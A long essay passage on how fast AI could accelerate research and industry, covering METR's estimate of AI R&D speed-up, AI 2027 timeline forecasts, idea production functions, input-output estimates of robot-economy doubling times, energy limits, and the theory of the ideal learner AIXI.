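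Software may be different. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling research generally more than doubled performance, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. That caution seems right, because computers also became much faster in the years such estimates cover, which let researchers test more ideas. A loop that ran on a fixed stock of chips would not have that advantage.

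This loop can't run forever, but it might have a long way to go. A person's brain performs very roughly $10^{24}$ basic operations while learning up to adulthood. On earlier trends, training a model two generations after GPT-4 would take around $10^{29}$. If that model were only as capable as a person, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, so software's training efficiency could double about 17 times before it even matched the brain's.

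### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence about the start of such a loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied research at the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) describes the study in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR examined internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

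The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. AI also does best on well-defined tasks. Outsiders have little chance of checking the result, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

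Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when overall progress, plausibly because of automation, is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The company said in its investor filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

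A doubled pace does not show that *r* is above 1. A tool that doubled every researcher's speed once and never improved again would also double the pace. The loop requires a speed-up that keeps growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That gives the loop some support, but a year is short and the number of chips is growing at the same time.

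The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, drew much stronger conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates that AI itself makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

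They reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try next, gives the second half of 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI boosts their work gives mid-2028. The runs of their full model that match METR's estimates give a median of February 2027. In a simpler model by Tom Davidson, who studies the software feedback loop, superintelligence arrives in about a year, assuming the loop accelerates.

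The forecasters' record is a reason to treat these dates with caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then put the chance of the speed-up they inferred three months later at less than 4%. They had therefore overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and underestimated it in late 2026. The newest dates also depend heavily on one report whose best evidence is secret.

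The companies may also choose to slow down. OpenAI had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, its leaders now speak of a "tandem" of people and machines and want an international body that could slow development if necessary.

### If ideas keep getting harder to find

AI research happens mostly on computers, so a faster pace there is weak evidence of what would happen in chemistry or medicine. Bloom and his colleagues found that across the United States economy, effective research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Perhaps adding many machine researchers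 would just use up the remaining easy ideas.

But the model already includes this decline, because β comes from Bloom's data. The table's 280 years therefore already allow for ideas becoming harder to find at the historical rate. People took most of a century to increase research effort about twentyfold, which machines would do in under two years at fivefold growth a year.

The reply is weaker where the model leaves the range of the data. Those data cover a roughly twentyfold rise, and the conservative scenario assumes one of ten million-fold. A different equation could fit the present equally well and behave very differently that far out. The economist Philip Trammell suggested one to MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of effort:

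$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta \ln S$$

This equation is based on the idea that a growing workforce first takes on the tasks that many researchers can do at once. The remaining tasks must be done one after another, so extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do. If progress responds to extra effort today just as it does under the original equation, ten million times as much effort makes progress only 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. The average over the ten years is about seven times the present rate, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress, even if ideas did not get any harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that under this equation the case "no longer seems clear".

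The shape of the equation may be the most important uncertainty in the model. Changing it might alter whether a century of progress fits into a decade, while going from fivefold to 25-fold growth in effort does not. We can't tell from existing data which shape is right at ten million times today's effort.

David Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion counts against the software feedback loop, and therefore against the aggressive scenario. A century of progress in a decade requires only that research effort grow 2.2-fold a year for ten years, without accelerating and without a feedback loop. Growth in AI research effort could slow a great deal from 25-fold a year and still exceed that rate. Thorstad's argument would defeat the conservative scenario only if the returns to AI research fell sharply within a few years of parity.

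### Experiments, trials and weak links

The equation includes only the thinking involved in research, which also requires manual work, instruments and time. If experiments take up half of a project's time, researchers would have to cut that experimental time to a fifth to finish the project ten times as fast, even if the thinking were instant.

The same arithmetic applies to any series of tasks that are all necessary. If nine out of ten tasks speed up, the tenth limits the overall pace. That task can be non-physical, such as getting a regulator's approval or getting several teams to agree on a design. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that AI will transform the economy only when systems pass certain thresholds in coordinating with one another, however skilled each is on its own.

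MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the need for experiments to slow progress, but not enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade. One reason they give is that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. If experiments are scarce, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones and analysing every result. Simulation can also replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and they estimate that laboratories working at the current rate would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one year. They add that AlphaFold does not fully explain how proteins behave, so biologists still need laboratory work to learn much of what matters in a drug.

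Laboratories would also receive more money, and people could run many more experiments at the same time until robots took over the work. This would help a great deal with some problems but hardly at all with others. A thousand trials of a treatment can run at once, but a trial that measures survival after five years still takes five years.

Their other main reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas could advance enough to make up a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This changes what the model measures. Its equation and exponents describe productivity across the economy, and a century of progress means a 3.5-fold rise in that productivity. A decade with a hundred years of new theorems but only ten years of new medicines, houses and vehicles would fall far short. Mathematics can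 also advance without practical benefit. In 2026, the new algorithm for multiplying matrices settled a famous question but is too cumbersome for any real computer. A century of ideas in ten years therefore looks much more likely than a century of improvements that people would notice.

### "The Eternal Complement"

*The Eternal Complement*, an essay by Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski for OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* blog in October 2026, centres on the gap between ideas and their execution. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文* contains a Chinese translation. Ball (2026) notes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that posts on the blog give their authors' views, not OpenAI's positions.

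Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Asirvatham and Mokski argue that brilliant ideas and the ability to carry them out are complements, and that carrying ideas out has become steadily more demanding. Galileo needed two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and took more than 300 organisations in 14 countries. They suggest that a billion Einsteins would still need people to quarry stone and keep the accounts.

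AI can now write code and build prototypes that used to take a whole team, so judgement about what is worth doing is scarcer than the ability to do it. The essay predicts that execution will become the bottleneck if AI starts to produce good ideas faster than laboratories, factories and power grids can act on them. For example, a superintelligence might design a hundred years of experiments in an afternoon, but they would still take a hundred years to run.

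How bad this gets depends on how far machines can reason before they have to test their ideas against the world. In what Asirvatham and Mokski call a civilisation of depth, machines can get very far by reasoning from first principles and finding new patterns in old data, and they run only the few experiments that nothing else can replace. Physicists similarly had reason to expect the Higgs boson decades before anyone detected it. In a civilisation of width, nature is too complicated for this, and each advance requires more equipment and organisation. Biology seems to fit the second description, because people still have to test new drugs on large numbers of patients however good the simulations are.

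MacAskill and Moorhouse are in effect betting on depth, since their replies about better experiments and simulations all describe ways to learn more from less contact with the world. The essay shows what the idea production function omits, though it does not show that this bet fails, and the real future will probably mix depth and width. In the function, ten million times as much thinking always produces more progress, but in a civilisation of width there is soon nothing left for the extra thinking to work on, and the speed of progress depends on how quickly industry can build laboratories and machines.

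### Human decisions do not speed up equally

If everything ran ten times faster, including people, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology would speed up while human thought and conversation stayed as slow as they are, and many institutions would keep their fixed timetables. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the key meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because American rules require at least 15 days' public notice. A tenfold acceleration would be like living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

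MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress, and they expect AI advisers to help. But somebody still has to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it, which takes time when the stakes are high.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. In the compressed century, it begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believes that war has broken out, Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

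## A robot economy that builds itself: how fast industry could follow ideas

New ideas are of little use without laboratories, chips and power stations, and people have to build those. A country that doubled its stock of machines today would not double its output, because it would have nobody to run the extra ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

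If AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies, factories could make their own workers. Robots would build mines, factories and power plants, and these would supply the parts and energy for more robots. Output could then compound without any new inventions. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

Robots may matter more for economic growth than machine scientists. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not. The growth in research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would therefore change daily life much faster if robots could also do the physical work.

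### From guided workers to microscopic machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, divides the process into three stages.

At first, people do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them in real time, and AI also reorganises whole factories. Forethought estimates that individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that former office workers would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

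Next, robots replace the human workers. The factories together must be able to make everything they contain, but no single robot has to copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and Forethought expects doubling to take about one year at the start of this stage. Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. After 15 doublings, in a little under six years, the doubling time would be 11 days.

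The last stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Small things are quicker to make than large ones. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could ever double. The comparison is weak because a fruit fly lives on sugar that plants have already made, and it does not have to smelt aluminium or manufacture chips.

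### How input-output tables give a doubling time

Binder's estimates rest on better evidence. They use the American input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

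The calculation is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy with only one product, which serves as both material and equipment. Suppose that $100 of equipment makes $150 of the product each year. The economy uses up $80 as materials and energy and $9 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $61 for new equipment. If the new equipment starts work at once, the stock grows at a rate of 0.61 a year and doubles in 0.693/0.61, or about 1.1 years. (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

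With many industries, the same balance has to hold for each of them at once:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry, and *g* is the growth rate. For each unit of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment it must own. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* at which everything still balances. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gets a *g* of 0.61 for the United States if labour is free and factories keep their present hours, the same rate as in the one-product example.

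He then adds the costs that this figure leaves out, one after another.

| Costs included so far | Doubling time at present factory hours | Doubling time with factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel extraction | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
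| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of about half of what the economy could reinvest | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Replacing workers with robots should have little effect on the doubling time, because robots should be cheap compared with what they produce. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, doing work that people are paid $30 an hour to do, pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time rises only to 2.1 years if factories keep their present hours, not counting the other costs.

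Forethought's estimate of about a year adds less support than it seems to, because Binder and a colleague suggested the method, according to the note. The method compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their equipment.

### Regulation, materials and disposable machines

An economy can't grow at these rates immediately. It would need to devote about 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1% now, and existing machine makers would first have to expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production would take roughly four years to double after full automation, then about two more to double again.

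The tables describe firms that already follow American regulations, so the estimates include what those firms spend on compliance. The estimates don't allow for governments that refuse permission or take a long time to grant it, and Binder assumes that the average delay for new structures is only six months. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, since any state that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

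He also thinks there are enough minerals. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed to possible exceptions such as gold, which is needed to make electronics and would be extremely expensive to extract from ordinary rock.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust it. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, and factories were staffed around the clock, the doubling time would be 1.5 years before counting construction delays and consumption. The extra mining equipment in the table therefore accounts for only part of the cost of giving up fossil fuels. Binder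 also agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough. For an economy that runs on clean energy and lets people consume half of the surplus, a doubling time of three years or more seems more realistic, even at 2030 costs.

On the other hand, a fast-growing economy would invest in lighter, cheaper equipment than people use now, even though it wears out sooner. If output doubles every year, it grows about a billion-fold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so for most of its life the machine adds very little to the total. Binder expects robot labour to cost about 8% of a human wage, which would help make old production methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel.

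With such changes, and no offices or canteens for human staff, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate assumes no regulatory delays and construction that always matches the fastest projects so far, so it is closer to a best case than a forecast.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If an economy would grow at rate *a* with no delay, and new equipment takes a time *τ* to start work, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

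$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With *a* at 1 a year, a six-month delay lowers *g* to 0.70 and lengthens the doubling time from about eight months to twelve. If the equipment were ten times as productive, with the same delay, *g* would rise only to 2.65, so the economy would grow less than four times as fast.

### How fast a power source can repay its energy

Another limit, which better machines can't remove, is that building a power source takes energy. Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day. The panel takes ten days to produce as much energy as was used to build it, a period called its energy payback time.

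Suppose that there are *N* such panels and that all their energy goes into making more. They produce 10*N* MJ a day, enough for *N*/10 new panels. For any payback time *T*, the fastest possible growth is

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{T}$$

so the growth rate cannot exceed 1/*T* and the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693*T*. For these panels that is about seven days. A real economy would grow more slowly, because it also needs energy for other things. Today's silicon panels take about a year to repay their energy, so an economy that ran on them could not double in much less than eight months, however good its robots were.

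According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a minimal solar power system that Binder designed could double within weeks. Its panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and rolls out over the ground like the sheeting farmers put on fields. Its light-absorbing layers are half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film only has to last a year, because an economy that doubles every few weeks would soon have far more new panels than old ones.

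With iron–air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes 0.90 MJ to build for each watt it delivers. One watt supplies 0.0864 MJ a day, so the system produces the energy used to build it in 0.90/0.0864, or about ten days. If this were the only limit, the system could double every week. But the smelters and factories that make the parts also take energy to build, which raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days, and delays raise it to 16. Other versions of the design give minimum doubling times from about ten days to a month.

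Nobody has yet manufactured such a film on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but it would need to last a year. The calculation also covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, which Binder thinks could hold growth back more than energy does. So the design shows that energy need not prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, but not whether the rest of industry could keep up.

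### Forty-four doublings to the Sun

The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (1.9 × 10¹³ watts). The Sun gives off 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, the figure in *On the possibility of the Dyson spheres observable beyond the infrared spectrum* (2018). A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star that captures its whole output. Reaching that level from today's energy use would take

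$$\log_2 \frac{3.83 \times 10^{26}}{1.9 \times 10^{13}} \approx 44 \text{ doublings.}$$

The table gives the time needed at last year's growth rate of 1.7% and at two much faster rates, if nothing interrupts the growth.

| Level of energy use | Doublings from today | At 1.7% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth as strongly as today's greenhouse gases | 6 | 250 years | 6 years | 3 months |
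| Output of Binder's solar film if it covered all land | 8 | 340 years | 8 years | 4 months |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 550 years | 13 years | 7 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,800 years | 44 years | 23 months |

Growth on Earth would hit its limits early on this curve. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of extra warming from greenhouse gases. Nobody needs to worry about it now, but six doublings would make the two about equal. Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting rise in temperature as

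$$\Delta T = T_0\left[\left(1+\frac{4Q}{(1-A)S}\right)^{1/4}-1\right]$$

where *T*₀ is Earth's temperature without the waste heat (about 288 kelvin), *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre), and *A* is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 30%. The formula gives 0.8°C of warming after six doublings, 3°C after eight and 12°C after ten. These figures may be a little low, because climate simulations of a smaller amount of waste heat gave somewhat more warming than the formula does. The full rise would also take time, since the oceans warm slowly. Even so, an economy that ran on nuclear power and doubled every year would have to stop growing on Earth, or find a way to cool the planet, within about a decade.

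Solar power heats Earth less than nuclear power does, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. If panels reflect 10% of the light where 30% would otherwise have gone back to space, the extra heat equals about 22% of the energy they absorb. A panel that turns a quarter of that energy into electricity therefore adds nearly one watt of heat for every watt of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant. Switching from nuclear to solar power postpones the problem by less than two doublings, and solar collectors run out of land after about eight doublings.

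Most of the growth would therefore have to happen in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that solar farms there could capture over a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, which accounts for 31 of the 44 doublings. Industry in space would start from almost nothing, so growth would probably slow for some years while the first mines and factories were built. Distance could slow growth after that too. If materials took six months to travel from mine to finished collector, an economy that could otherwise double every 16 days would double only every two and a half months, according to the delay formula. Factories next to their mines would avoid most of this delay, but they would have to make nearly everything on site, including chips.

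### What the growth rates leave out

The growth rates in the tables are maximums, not forecasts. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That is true of the tables, which show how fast equipment could multiply if its owners wanted that above all else. They don't show whether AI will be able to do every physical job, or whether owners and governments would choose such growth.

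Binder gives some reasons to expect a robot economy to grow quickly. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose other tasks had been automated could do the remaining ones. This assumes that they would have the right skills and want the work. He also argues that competition would push countries to reinvest. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

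Demand might run out before resources do. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all these goods. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is between three and four doublings. Luxuries and new kinds of goods might account for a few more. It is much harder to see why people would want 44 doublings. Other readers suggested arms races and projects to remake the world for an ideology or religion. So the case for an industrial explosion is a good deal stronger for the first few doublings than for the later ones.

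*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against expecting very fast growth and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate or where physical bottlenecks would appear.

Epoch AI thinks part of this uncertainty comes from a lack of effort. Many people have studied how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would be to develop. Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state what AI they assume (for example, a billion systems that each match a top human expert), and then estimate the time or resources needed. Such work has sometimes succeeded. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel,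 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to support its case, and a fair test would also count the failures.

Binder's solar power system is the only public example of this approach that Epoch AI could think of. Binder estimates how fast the system could multiply once it existed, but allows decades of engineering progress for developing the film and batteries without estimating how much AI would shorten that time. Nanotechnology has been analysed even less, and Epoch AI considers comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence.

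Chips would be a good next case. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that the industry is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to make, that even enormous spending might not double its output every year. Binder doubts this because chips make up only a small share of the equipment a robot economy needs, but he says he hasn't investigated it in detail. Even if chips are a small share of the cost, a shortage could still stop everything else, since robots can't work without them.

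## The ideal learner AIXI and what no machine can know

Growth models like MacAskill and Moorhouse's assume that more research always increases knowledge. To find out where learning might stop, some computer scientists have described a perfect learner, which nobody can build but which real machines can be compared with. The best-known model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Other limits, including those from logic and chaos, apply to any machine, however it learns.

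### How AIXI predicts and plans

AIXI makes its predictions by a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Imagine a universal computer *U*, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits as if from coin flips. The probability that it prints something beginning with the sequence *x* is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Short programs, which are the simple explanations, therefore start with far more weight than long ones.

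Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" five times and then only ones, and is 20 bits longer because it has to specify where to switch. Both fit the data, but the first has about a million times the weight, so the predictor is almost certain that a 0 comes next. If a 1 appears instead, the first program no longer fits and the second gains weight. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, applied to every hypothesis that a computer can express.

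AIXI adds actions. In each cycle it acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give its planning rule, which for an agent that lives for *m* cycles is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

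Here *a* stands for actions, *e* for percepts and *r* for rewards, and ξ is the version of Solomonoff's prior in which percepts depend on actions. AIXI considers each action, each percept that might follow, the best next action in each case, and so on to the end of its life. It then takes the first action in the plan with the highest expected reward. With two actions and two percepts, planning ten cycles ahead requires comparing about a million possible futures.

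Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". This means that no agent earns more expected reward averaged across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. A specialist may still do better in any one environment.

### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff also proved a limit on how wrong his predictor can be in total. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state it as

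$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\sum_{x_t}\bigl(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where μ gives the true probabilities and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes them. The proof is short.

1. The true environment is one of the hypotheses, with weight $2^{-K}$. So the predictor gives any sequence at least $2^{-K}$ times its true probability.
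2. Taking logarithms, its total loss can exceed that of a predictor who knew the truth by at most *K* bits, or *K* ln 2 in natural units.
3. The expected squared error at each step is never larger than the expected extra loss at that step, so the squared errors add up to at most *K* ln 2.

For *K* = 1,000 (a program of only 125 bytes), the total is at most 693, however many observations there are. If the data are zeros and ones, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total (0.01 for each symbol), so the predictor can be that far off at most about 35,000 times on average. In an environment without randomness, the predictor gives the correct symbol a probability below one half at most 1,000 times.

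The error is an average over the sequences that the environment might produce, and *K* applies to the environment's probabilities, not to one particular run of data. If only one of the two symbols counts towards the error, the bound halves to about 347. The coin-flip definition of *M* adds a fixed constant to the right-hand side, as in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

The bound limits the total number of errors but not when they happen, and it can be very loose. Chernov and his co-authors imagine an environment that shows the same random-looking picture forever. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in full colour takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the bound allows millions of errors. But any sensible learner expects the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Their improved bound, which accounts for what the predictor has already seen, allows only a small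 fixed number of errors.

A similar guarantee holds against rival predictors, even if the world follows no computable law. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that, on any data, a mixture of predictors loses at most a fixed number of bits to each of its members. Take any text predictor that fits in one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Over the 100 million words that a child hears by age 13, Solomonoff's method would lose to it by at most 0.08 bits per word. So a completely general learner could in principle learn language from a child's share of words, if a short program for predicting language exists. If the best predictor needs 160 million numbers of 16 bits each, like the small model Pythia-160m, the guarantee weakens to 26 bits per word. That is worthless, because picking at random from 50,000 words would lose only 16 bits per word.

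### Nobody can build it

AIXI is uncomputable, and more chips would not change that. To calculate *M*(*x*), a computer would have to know which programs will eventually print *x*, and some of them will run for a very long time before they do.

A cleverer design can't avoid this. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing whichever of the two symbols has the lower one (either symbol, if they are equal). The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it, but the predictor never learns it. So every buildable learner misses patterns that some other buildable learner would find.

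Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length *l* that run for at most time *t* per cycle. He proved that it is at least as good as any other agent within those bounds, by a measure that requires agents to prove their own claims about future reward. But its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, and for programs of 1,000 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$.

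A more practical approach is to train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor, using the output of huge numbers of random programs. Li and Teng (2026) calculated in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much error a slightly imperfect imitation adds. If its extra loss is η bits, averaged over all environments, the additional squared error is also about η on average, but of order $\eta \cdot 2^K$ in the worst environments. Leaving out constant factors, an extra loss of a thousandth of a bit could add an error of about 1,000 in an environment with *K* = 20, where the exact predictor's total error is at most 14. The network can fail this badly after an opening sequence that almost never occurs in training, because mistakes there hardly affect the average loss. Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain why language models score well on benchmarks and fail on rare kinds of task.

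### It stands outside the world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI considers only environments that are computable or nearly so. It is harder to compute than any of them, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. It can't represent the possibility that something in the world will alter AIXI's program, and it can't properly model another AIXI.

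The most successful repair uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. When a definite answer would create a contradiction, it answers at random. Agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to players who don't know the rules of their game, and shows that the strategies are "limit-computable", meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

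Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else, which changes how it behaves. Suppose two identical agents must each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard game theory, both should defect. An agent that predicts its own actions expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

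Another new design, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), has no model of the world. It predicts only how much reward its actions will bring, and it is the first agent of this kind proven to eventually become almost optimal. All these agents are still far beyond what any real computer can run. Wyeth and Hutter add that nobody knows how even the reflective version would handle improving itself.

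### It depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so *K* depends on the choice of computer *U*. This is tolerable for prediction. If a 300-bit program translates from one machine's language to another's, *K* rises from 1,000 to at most 1,300, and the bound rises from 693 to at most 901.

The choice of prior can be disastrous for an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a "dogmatic" prior for any computable policy, however foolish. This prior gives nearly all its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the prior is built with a threshold of 0.01, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from any deviation, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more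 than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because it would have to deviate to find out.

Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments. The dogmatic prior makes that measure depend on the choice of machine too. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum under another machine's prior, and almost any fixed policy can score close to the maximum if the prior is chosen to suit it.

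More exploration helps because the agent tests whether the dangers it expects are real, but an agent that tries everything will not survive long in a world with real dangers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the choice of universal machine matters little once everyone agrees on one minimal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that averaging over all universal machines leads back to the same class of priors, so averaging does not produce a neutral machine. Agreement would probably exclude priors as contrived as the dogmatic one, but it would not prove that the chosen machine suits our universe. AIXI is therefore a fairly solid benchmark for prediction and a much weaker one for action.

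### Logic: programs that nobody can foresee

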